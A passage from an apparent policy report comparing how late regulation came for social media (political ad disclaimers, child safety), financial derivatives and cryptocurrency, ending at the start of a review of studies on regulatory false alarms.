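That October the commission asked for comments on whether to rewrite the rule. Facebook replied with a plain version of the too-early claim. Colin Stretch, one of its senior lawyers, wrote that the agency "should not stand in the way of innovation" and warned that new rules would soon be obsolete, according to the Daily Herald's *How Facebook fought to avoid political ad disclosure rules*. Six of the eight comments the commission received favoured updating the rule, but it then did not pursue the matter for five years.

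### From the 2016 election to the 2022 rule

In 2014 Ann Ravel, then vice-chair of the Federal Election Commission, warned that its rules had not kept up with social media. Her Republican colleagues replied that financial disclosure could threaten the internet's free market in political ideas. In 2015 she warned that Vladimir Putin could meddle in American elections.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company linked to the Kremlin, spent more than $100,000 on Facebook ads around the 2016 U.S. election, often posing as Americans. Facebook first estimated that 10 million of its users had seen Russia-linked content, and later raised the figure to 126 million.

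Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, told CNN that Facebook's resistance had helped create the secrecy behind this interference. It is less clear that a disclaimer rule would have stopped the interference. The Daily Herald notes that most of the Russian ads were about divisive issues such as immigration and race, while the disclaimer rules mainly covered ads for or against a candidate. A foreign agency willing to invent American identities could also have lied in a disclaimer. Clear rules might still have led Facebook to check who was paying for ads, which it began to do only after the scandal.

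In October 2017 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have applied the disclaimer rules for television, radio and print to online political ads. Its sponsors hoped to pass it by early 2018, AdExchanger reported. Facebook, Google and Twitter now told the FEC that they generally supported more regulation. Facebook's reason was that its own voluntary checks could drive secretive advertisers to less transparent platforms. William Daley had conceded the same free-rider problem in privacy in 2000.

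The bill failed anyway. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, and that version died in committee in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. In September 2026, Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). The 2016 election was such a moment, but Congress did not pass Warner's bill.

The FEC did eventually act. It proposed new rules in March 2018, held a hearing that summer and published two competing proposals in 2019. The commissioners approved a rule on 1 December 2022, and it took effect on 1 March 2023, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022). The length of the delay depends on the starting point:

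| Counting from | Time until the commission approved the rule |
|---|---|
| Facebook's request, April 2011 | 11 years 7 months |
| Ravel's public warning, October 2014 | About 8 years |
| News of the Russian ads, September 2017 | About 5 years |

Six federal elections, three of them presidential, took place between the request and the rule.

The commission learned little about small ads in the additional years. Under the final rule, an online ad must normally display its disclaimer. If the disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the ad, the sponsor may name whoever paid and put the rest one click away, as the Federal Election Commission's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) explains. In 2010, Google had already offered to put the full text behind a link, a solution that Facebook's lawyers argued against in 2011.

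Stretch's warning about obsolete rules was partly right. The 2006 rule referred to websites, so it was awkward to apply to phone apps and smart televisions, and the commission had to widen the wording. But the exemption he wanted would have become obsolete even sooner. It was based on a 160-character limit, and by 2017 Facebook was selling video and slideshow ads to political advertisers.

The rule still does not cover most issue ads. Enforcement stopped soon after the rule took effect, because the commission lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that a year later the commission could not investigate, issue fines or write rules.

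### Child safety and self-regulation

Governments first tried to protect young users through agreements with the companies. In 2008 MySpace and Facebook promised nearly all the US state attorneys general that they would make their sites safer for minors. In 2009 the leading networks in Europe signed a set of safety principles drawn up with the European Commission. When the Commission had 14 sites tested two years later, only Bebo and MySpace limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default.

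Companies also resisted stricter rules. In 2012, when the FTC was updating its children's privacy rules, Facebook, Google, Apple and others objected to parts of the proposal, saying among other things that it would discourage companies from making products for children. By April 2018 Facebook's position had softened. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told senators that the question was what the right regulation would be, not whether there should be any.

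Outsiders had little way of checking how safe the platforms were. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) calls the companies' later programmes giving researchers access to data "helpful but imperfect", and notes that researchers formed a coalition after struggling to get or keep access.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving the company. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the findings covered only people who already had such problems, and that more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety. Because the surveys recorded only what teenagers believed, they could not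 establish Instagram's actual effects. But the company had known for at least two years that many girls blamed Instagram, while its executives publicly emphasised the benefits of social media.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, told the Senate in 2023 about another internal survey, in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. That survey is easier to interpret than one about body image because the teenagers were reporting specific events on the platform.

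### A federal bill that keeps stalling

The leading federal proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which senators introduced in 2022 after the Haugen disclosures. It would place a duty of care on platforms, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate approved it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026). Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025 with an added provision to stop officials from using the duty of care to punish speech that the First Amendment protects, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

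In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It calls for platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against dangers such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and requires parental controls, but leaves out the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that supporters of the Senate bill attacked the House version as too weak. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, warned that it could shield companies in court. Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise for the Democrats, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling", because states could still pass stricter laws.

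A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Senators had already dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Both chambers now want a child-safety law but have backed different bills.

Congress can regulate platforms when it agrees on the harm. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act by huge majorities. The act gives platforms 48 hours after the subject complains to remove intimate images published without that person's consent. Hardly anyone defends publishing such images, and platforms can comply without predicting effects on teenagers' mental health.

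### State laws and jury verdicts

States acted sooner, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged many of their laws under the First Amendment. Arkansas passed a law in 2023 that required age checks for new users and parental consent for minors. A federal judge blocked it that August, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2025. Another judge struck down a similar Ohio law the following month.

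California tried to regulate design with its Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022, which would have made companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it pressed companies into judging and restricting lawful speech. The court sent the rest of the law back to the trial judge, who blocked the law again in 2025.

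Some later rulings favoured the states. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Two months later it let Mississippi enforce its social-media law while litigation continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September an appeals court allowed most of a California law restricting algorithmic feeds for minors.

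Families, school districts and states also sued the companies under ordinary negligence and consumer protection law. They focused on features such as endless scrolling, partly to get around Section 230. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had started using their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

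The verdicts lend some support to Dickinson's view that courts can handle new technologies with general law. But they came more than 20 years after Facebook launched, and an award to one user cannot set standards for every platform.

### Lobbying, the Constitution and disputed evidence

The long delay in the United States has at least three separate causes, and only some of the difficulty arose because legislators waited.

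Lobbying did grow stronger over time. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, far more than Facebook could have afforded in its early years. In 2011 Facebook's lawyers helped produce the tie at the FEC. But the companies publicly supported disclosure from 2017, and the commission took another five years, so later deadlock between the parties probably mattered more than lobbying in that case. Industry has also been divided over KOSA, which Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed. Civil-liberties groups that share few of Meta's interests also oppose these bills. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call that the government may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech".

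The First Amendment was an obstacle to regulation from the beginning. The Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online in 1997 and a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. A law restricting what teenagers saw on MySpace in 2006 would have faced a similar challenge. Waiting may have helped the states, because the Texas ruling of 2025 made age checks easier to defend. The Constitution was less of an obstacle to regulating political ads, since the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for them by 8 votes to 1 in *Citizens United* (2010).

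The third cause is disagreement over how much harm social media does. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that phones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety after about 2010. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation does not show whether technology use changed well-being. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which adults were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier but knew less about the news.

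This fits Parson's finding that new mechanisms of harm lead to delay and conflict. The mechanism is hard to identify here because a feed that worsens one teenager's depression may relieve another's loneliness.

### Countries that legislated late

Legislators elsewhere did pass broad platform laws after the companies had become powerful:

| Law | Proposed | Passed | Main duties began |
|---|---|---|---|
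| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025; July 2025 for protecting children |
| Australian minimum age | November 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 |

The European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The British law requires platforms, supervised by the regulator Ofcom, to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. Australia requires the main social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

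None of these places has an equivalent of the First Amendment, and in Britain and Australia a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass its bills. Australia's parliament passed its bill in about a week. In Britain, more than six years passed between the first proposal and the date the duties protecting children took effect.

The early evidence on whether the laws work is mostly about compliance. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme from Europe after the Commission questioned whether it was addictive. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and running an inadequate archive of advertisements. But enforcement was slow, as the fine came two years after the investigation began.

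After Britain's age-check rules took effect in July 2025, British visits to Pornhub fell by nearly half within about two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Downloads of virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped at the same time, so some of the missing visitors were probably still using the site but were harder to count. Some small forums closed or blocked British users to avoid the cost and risk of complying.

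In the first weeks of Australia's ban on social media for children, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The law changed what companies did, but that figure is not a count of children who stopped using social media, since one child can have several accounts and some children quickly found ways back. It will take years to learn whether the ban improved children's mental health.

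A separate European law on political advertising led Google and Meta to stop selling political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, shortly before its detailed transparency rules took effect. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Elias and colleagues had worried in 2011 that strict rules would take a cheap means of campaigning away from little-known candidates, and this happened in Europe. The American rule was much simpler, and the platforms kept selling political ads under it.

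### Would early rules have made a better online world?

In January 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, disputed the idea that the history of social media is a reason to regulate AI early. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* makes three main points. People disagree about what a better online world would look like, since some want platforms to remove more controversial content and others less. Even people with the same goal disagree about the means, as Congress's failure to pass a privacy law shows. Rules also often backfire, as when a law against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. If legislators cannot agree now, ITIF argues, they could hardly have agreed 20 years ago "without the knowledge we have today".

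This argument fits political advertising poorly. Legislators had already agreed that voters should know who pays for campaign ads, and had required disclosure in other media for decades. In 2011 a workable rule fell one vote short. ITIF could argue more convincingly that the rule might have achieved little, because it would have missed most of the Russian ads.

Its argument is much stronger on child safety. Legislators still disagree about whether to restrict content, change designs or exclude children, and each option has drawbacks. An age limit can cut an isolated teenager off from friends. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects that even the House bill would push platforms to collect identity documents or scan faces. A law passed in 2006 would probably have focused on adult strangers contacting children on MySpace, and might have done nothing about recommendation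 algorithms.

But much of today's knowledge came from a whistleblower and from lawsuits, not simply with time, as ITIF suggests. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and then ended the work without publishing the results. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Lawmakers could have required companies early on to share such research with regulators without first agreeing on what a better internet looks like, and outside scientists could have judged the method.

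### The four predictions for social media

Most of the evidence that might have changed the FEC's decision on political ads was already available in 2011. The Russian campaign was new information, but it had more to do with foreign buyers and issue ads than with whether a disclaimer would fit. For child safety, waiting did produce important evidence, though companies held some of it for years and researchers still disagree about how large the harm is.

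Rules on social media came late and left gaps. The United States took more than 11 years to get a rule on political ads, and in late 2026 it still had no general federal law on children's safety on social media. Europe, Britain and Australia did pass laws, which counts against the claim that powerful platforms can't be regulated. Some of the difficulty in the United States also predates the platforms.

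The harm from unlabelled political ads may have been modest. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter and found no meaningful relationship between seeing its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not study Facebook, or the damage to public trust when the interference became known. Harm to children is a more serious problem for the claim that it is too early to regulate. Some of the lawsuits concern suicides and sexual exploitation, which no later law or payment can repair, although nobody has a reliable count of how many cases the platforms caused.

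The prediction that early rules would do lasting damage was barely tested in the United States, because courts blocked so many state laws before they took effect. Google offered to link its political ads to a full disclaimer in 2010, and its advertising business continued to grow, so a similar requirement would hardly have crippled Facebook. A broad early law on children's use of social media would have been riskier. Even late rules, written with much more information, can drive out services that people valued, as happened with small forums in Britain and political ads in Europe.

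## Financial derivatives and cryptocurrency, 1998 to the present

Congress never agreed on a general law for social media, but it has passed two major laws on finance after years of holding back. It passed one after a crisis in derivatives and the other after the cryptocurrency industry had asked for a law of its own.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. In one kind of derivative, called a swap, a company that owes interest at a variable rate agrees with a bank to pay a fixed rate and receive the variable one, which protects the company if rates rise. In the United States, standardised derivatives called futures trade on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Banks and their customers usually negotiate swaps privately, and in 1993 the CFTC exempted many swaps from most of its rules.

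### The CFTC asks a question

By 1998 the private market had grown quickly, and some users had lost a lot of money. In May the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether its rules needed changing. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), it asked about capital, record-keeping and reporting, but also about loosening existing restrictions. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would not apply any new restrictions retroactively.

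The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds, objected at once. In June they asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from making new rules on swaps. *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* explains why.

Summers's main argument was about legal certainty. Futures had to trade on an exchange, so if a court decided that certain swaps were futures, those swaps could be illegal and the losing side might refuse to pay. He thought the CFTC had raised this danger just by implying it had authority over swaps. He also said business was starting to move abroad. He saw "no clear evidence of a need" for more regulation and thought anyone who wanted it had to prove the need.

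Immaturity played only a small part in the argument. Summers warned against giving up an early lead in a fast-moving industry, but he put the market at around $26 trillion. That is its notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, which is far larger than the amount at risk. The Securities Industry Association (1998), a trade group, argued that the CFTC had no authority to decide the matter and that Congress should settle it.

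A law could have addressed the real concern about legal certainty by making swaps enforceable, while still requiring dealers to report them and hold collateral. The proposed ban also made it harder to find the evidence Summers wanted, because the CFTC was considering rules on reporting, among other subjects.

That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. According to Born (2011), in *Deregulation*, it held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed the temporary ban a few weeks later.

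Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November, her successor and the other three agency heads on the President's Working Group on Financial Markets recommended that Congress permanently exclude most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the commodities law. Their report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), again stressed legal certainty and innovation. It acknowledged that regulation might be needed later, and the members promised to keep watching.

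The law Congress passed in December 2000 generally followed these recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*. The law also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to the contracts. A regulator who later saw a problem would therefore need a new act of Congress to deal with it.

### The crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

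The market grew more than sevenfold after that, to a notional value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. It included credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a debt goes unpaid. The insurance group AIG sold $79 billion of these on risky mortgage securities and set aside no capital, because it never expected to pay. When it could not post the collateral it owed, the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Born adds that the panic was worse because nobody could see who owed what to whom.

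The official commission that investigated the crisis called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was a member and had her own record to defend, and the commission's four Republican members refused to endorse its report. Even the majority put much of the blame on reckless mortgage lending, which the Federal Reserve already had the power to restrict. As a later CFTC chairman testified, Europe and Asia had not regulated private derivatives either, so strict American rules in 1998 might have moved some of the risk to London. The CFTC's questions might also have led to no rule at all. But the agency was right to ask about collateral and reporting, and after 2000 it could do nothing about either.

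Congress reversed course in July 2010, less than two years after the AIG rescue, by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. The act requires many standard swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. Dealers must register with a regulator and report their trades.

It had become possible to regulate a very large market with rich defenders again, but only after a recession in which Americans lost more than eight million jobs. The government eventually recovered its money from AIG with a profit, while most people who lost a job or a home had no such recovery. Political support for strict rules faded fairly soon. In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of a provision that would have forced banks to move their riskier swaps into separate companies.

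### Bitcoin comes to Washington

Bitcoin began in January 2009, during the financial crisis. Its users record payments on a shared public ledger called a blockchain, so they do not need a bank to keep the accounts. In 1997, the Clinton White House had thought electronic money too new for detailed rules, and bitcoin's supporters later made a similar argument.

In March 2013 the US Treasury said that bitcoin exchanges must follow the same rules against money laundering as other money-transfer companies. Two Senate committees held hearings that November, weeks after the FBI had shut down Silk Road, an online drug market whose customers paid in bitcoin. Officials told the senators that digital currencies had legitimate uses and that existing laws already let them pursue criminals. Patrick Murck of the Bitcoin Foundation, an industry group, made a moderate form of the too-early claim. He broadly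 accepted the Treasury's rules but feared that heavier ones would drive a young industry abroad. The hearings led to no new law.

Three months later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, stopped withdrawals. About 850,000 bitcoins, worth nearly half a billion dollars, were missing, though the company later found 200,000 of them. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, credits journalists with exposing the theft and says their reporting led exchanges to improve security. From 2017 Japan also required exchanges to register and to keep customers' assets separate from their own.

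New York regulated virtual-currency businesses sooner. Its financial regulator proposed a special licence for them in July 2014, softened the draft after thousands of comments, and issued the final rules in June 2015. Licensed companies had to hold capital, protect customers' assets, guard against hacking and get approval for major new products. The exchange Bitstamp said its application cost about $100,000.

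At least ten companies, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New Yorkers that August instead of applying for a licence. By January 2017 the state had granted only three, although a couple of exchanges operated under trust-company charters. This is good evidence that early rules can drive out firms, especially small ones, and leave customers with fewer choices.

### Old securities law, new tokens

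Kreps argues that Congress rarely needs to write new statutes for new technologies because older ones often apply. Cryptocurrency was a hard case for this argument. In 2017 start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling new digital tokens to the public. That July the SEC said such tokens could count as securities under a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. A token meets the test if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. The seller must then register the offering and disclose its finances, or qualify for an exemption.

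The old securities law could be powerful. In 2020 the messaging company Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors who had paid for tokens it had not yet issued. But companies complained that they often could not tell which tokens were securities until the SEC sued someone. A senior SEC official had said in 2018 that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was not a security. In 2021 the SEC let Coinbase, the largest American exchange, list its shares, and in 2023 it sued Coinbase over the business described in its listing documents. In July 2023 a judge ruled that the company Ripple had broken the law when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold it on exchanges.

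Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The agency refused, and in January 2025 an appeals court found that it had not adequately explained why. The industry argued that even a demanding statute would have done less harm than the lack of clear rules, because companies could have planned around it. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, also blamed the lack of clear rules for pushing American investors to offshore exchanges.

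Much of this is persuasive. A company that is sued learns years later what it should have done, which makes lawsuits a poor way to set standards for storing customers' assets. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025, replied that the law was clear and that companies did not want to follow it. Both sides could be partly right, since some tokens plainly met the 1946 test and others did not. The industry had also asked for restraint on new rules in 2013. Without a new statute, regulators were always likely to rely on the old ones.

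### The collapses of 2022

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. TerraUSD relied on holders being able to swap it for a sister token, Luna, instead of on a dollar held in reserve for each coin. In May 2022 holders rushed to sell, and the two tokens lost about $40 billion in market value within days. Celsius, which took in customers' cryptocurrency and promised high returns, froze withdrawals in June and owed its users about $4.7 billion.

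FTX, one of the largest exchanges in the world, failed in November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison put customers' losses at $8 billion.

FTX's customers later recovered more than most people expected. Under the bankruptcy plan, most were due about 119% of their claims, but the court valued those claims at the prices of November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $17,000. When the court approved the plan in October 2024, the price was above $60,000. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX was due about a third of what it was worth by then.

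Stealing customers' deposits was already a crime, so punishing it required no new law. On prevention, two FTX subsidiaries offer a useful comparison. LedgerX, a derivatives exchange regulated by the CFTC, had to keep customers' money separate, and that money was still there after FTX collapsed. FTX's Japanese exchange was subject to the separation rules that Japan had introduced after the failure of Mt. Gox. It reopened withdrawals in February 2023, two years before the main bankruptcy plan made its first payments.

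New York's licence also looks better in this light. Neither FTX's American exchange nor Voyager, a crypto lender that failed that summer, served New Yorkers. But New York's attorney general said that more than 26,000 residents had invested with Celsius, which had not registered in the state.

### The industry asks for its own law

By then large companies had mostly stopped saying it was too early to regulate. In October 2021 Coinbase proposed a new federal framework with a single regulator for digital assets. In 2022 Bankman-Fried lobbied for a Senate bill that would have had the CFTC regulate trading in bitcoin and similar tokens.

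The industry then spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Fairshake, a network of political committees funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put more than $130 million into congressional races. About $40 million went towards defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, though he might well have lost without that spending, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points. The network backed candidates from both parties, which gave members of each a reason to stay on good terms with it.

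In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. Congress then took up the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery, and Trump signed it in July.

The act requires an issuer to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins. Issuers must publish the make-up of these reserves every month and may not pay holders interest. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders have first claim on the reserves. The act takes effect no later than January 2027.

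These protections would have ruled out a payment stablecoin built like TerraUSD, but regulators had wanted stricter ones. In 2021 a later version of the working group behind the 1999 derivatives report, joined by two bank regulators, asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins. The act allows subsidiaries of insured banks to issue them, but also non-bank companies that qualify under federal or state rules, according to a summary in Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025).

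The wider bill, the Clarity Act, concerns the trading of other digital assets. The House passed it 294 to 134 on 17 July 2025, according to The Lobby News' *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), and the Senate Banking Committee later approved it 15 to 9. The bill would give most oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the SEC. As NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains, the CFTC is far smaller than the SEC, and critics saw the choice as a way to avoid close scrutiny. Industry executives denied this.

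Shortly before the Senate voted on the CLARITY Act, Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase told NPR, "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated." On 15 September 2026 the bill got 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to go forward, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). Senators had not resolved whether companies could pay rewards to stablecoin holders. Banks fear that such rewards would get around the ban on interest and draw away their deposits.

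Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* reported that Democrats said the bill's ethics rules were too weak. According to Roll Call, the main sticking point was a provision that would restrict Trump and other public officials. Trump's family had gone into the cryptocurrency business, so the dispute had little to do with how well anyone understood the technology.

The bill lapses on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass before then and expects a Democratic revision instead. On 1 December, two House Democrats raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

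This table compares what federal regulators sought with what Congress has done so far. The request in the second row comes from a 2022 report by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior federal regulators.

| Subject | What regulators sought | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue stablecoins | Insured banks only | Bank subsidiaries and approved non-banks, under the GENIUS Act |
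| Trading in tokens that are not securities | Federal rule-making power over the market | No law; the Clarity Act would give the power to the CFTC |
| Trading in tokens that are securities | SEC registration under existing law | Existing law still applies, but the SEC enforces it far less |

The later difficulty therefore affected the content of the law more than whether Congress could pass one. An industry that wants a statute can help pass it, but it will also have views on which agency should enforce it and how strictly. As with privacy, some of the strongest opposition to the wider bill came from people who wanted tougher rules. Still, a law that departs from what regulators wanted is not always worse. A company that keeps a dollar of safe assets behind every coin may be less likely to fail than a bank that lends out its deposits, and a rule allowing only banks to issue coins would have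 protected banks from competition.

### Europe's licence and China's ban

The European Union wrote a single law for most of the crypto industry. After Facebook's 2019 plan for a global digital currency alarmed governments, the European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation in September 2020, and it became law in 2023. A company authorised in one member state can operate in all of them, which gives the industry much of the certainty it wanted in the United States. In return, exchanges must safeguard customers' assets, and stablecoin issuers need authorisation and reserves.

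The rules on stablecoins began to apply in June 2024 and those on exchanges that December, with a transition period for existing firms until July 2026. The rules came too late for Europeans who had money at FTX, and it is too soon to say how well they work. One drawback is already visible. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, did not seek authorisation, and major exchanges stopped offering its coin to European customers.

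China went much further. It barred banks from handling bitcoin in 2013, closed exchanges and banned token sales in 2017, and outlawed cryptocurrency trading and mining, the computing work that keeps the bitcoin ledger running, in 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of bitcoin mining fell from about three-quarters in 2019 to zero in July 2021, but was back to around a fifth by early 2022. The Chinese government, which has few legal limits on its power, could quickly close most of a large industry, but it could not stop people from using foreign exchanges such as FTX, which had about 8% of its customers in mainland China.

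### The four predictions in finance

Waiting produced evidence in both cases, but legislators often did not act on it. Congress banned new CFTC rules even after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox lost its customers' assets in 2014, eight years before FTX did. Waiting was more useful for stablecoins. They hardly existed in 2013, so a law passed then would probably have missed them, and TerraUSD's collapse later showed why reserves matter.

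Congress later passed rules for both, but it took a severe crisis for derivatives and the industry's support for cryptocurrency. The FTX scandal alone was not enough because its losses fell mostly on cryptocurrency users, while AIG's failure threatened the wider banking system. Fairshake's spending also followed within two years of the scandal.

This difference also affected who was harmed. Many people who suffered in the 2008 crisis had never heard of a credit default swap. Most people who lost money in 2022 had chosen to buy cryptocurrency, although they had not agreed to let anyone take their deposits. The damage did not spread further partly because regulators had discouraged banks from holding much cryptocurrency, so rules already gave the financial system some protection.

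New York's licence is the best evidence that early rules do damage, and some of the companies that left stayed away for years. The warning that derivatives trading would move abroad has less support. In surveys by the Bank for International Settlements, the American share of trading in interest-rate derivatives was about 24% in 2010 and 32% in 2019, after the Dodd-Frank rules had taken effect. But other major economies had agreed to similar rules by then, whereas the United States would have been acting alone in 1998.

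## Studies of false alarms, overestimated costs and rules that came too soon

Supporters of early regulation can cite derivatives and opponents can cite New York's cryptocurrency licence, but neither case shows how often waiting, or acting early, turns out badly. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out by studying many warnings or rules at once, mostly in health and environmental policy, which have decades of records.

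### Warnings that governments ignored

The best-known collection comes from the European Environment Agency, which supplies governments with environmental data. In 2001, the agency published a first volume of 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos and asked whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 case studies, including one on lead in petrol.

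Action often took decades, but the delay varied a lot, as these four cases show:

| Hazard | Early warning | Main restriction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reports harm to workers | 1999: Britain bans most remaining uses | 101 |
| Lead in petrol | 1925: American scientists warn of widespread poisoning | 2000: the EU ends general sale | 75 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1974: chemists predict damage to the ozone layer | 1987: governments agree the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
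| Tributyltin boat paint | Late 1970s: French oyster beds fail | 1982: France bans it on small boats | A few |

The figure for asbestos is so high partly because of the dates chosen for the start and end of the count. Britain issued its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, and the evidence in 1898 was much weaker than it later became. The second volume also includes five stories that show the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk.

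The editors chose hazards that scientists already knew to be harmful. This is a reasonable way to study how officials come to ignore good warnings, but it cannot show how often warnings are good, because nobody listed the ones that turned out to be wrong.

### Counting false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases in which a government had allegedly regulated a health or environmental risk needlessly (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*). Most of the cases came from a handful of authors, several of them critics of regulation.

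Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had since concluded, with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more), that the risk was not real. Action could be a ban or a warning label, for example, but not a decision to study the risk further. To judge what scientists had concluded, Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international scientific bodies, then on reviews by national bodies, and on journal articles where there was neither.

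Only four of the 88 passed:

- **Swine flu:** in 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
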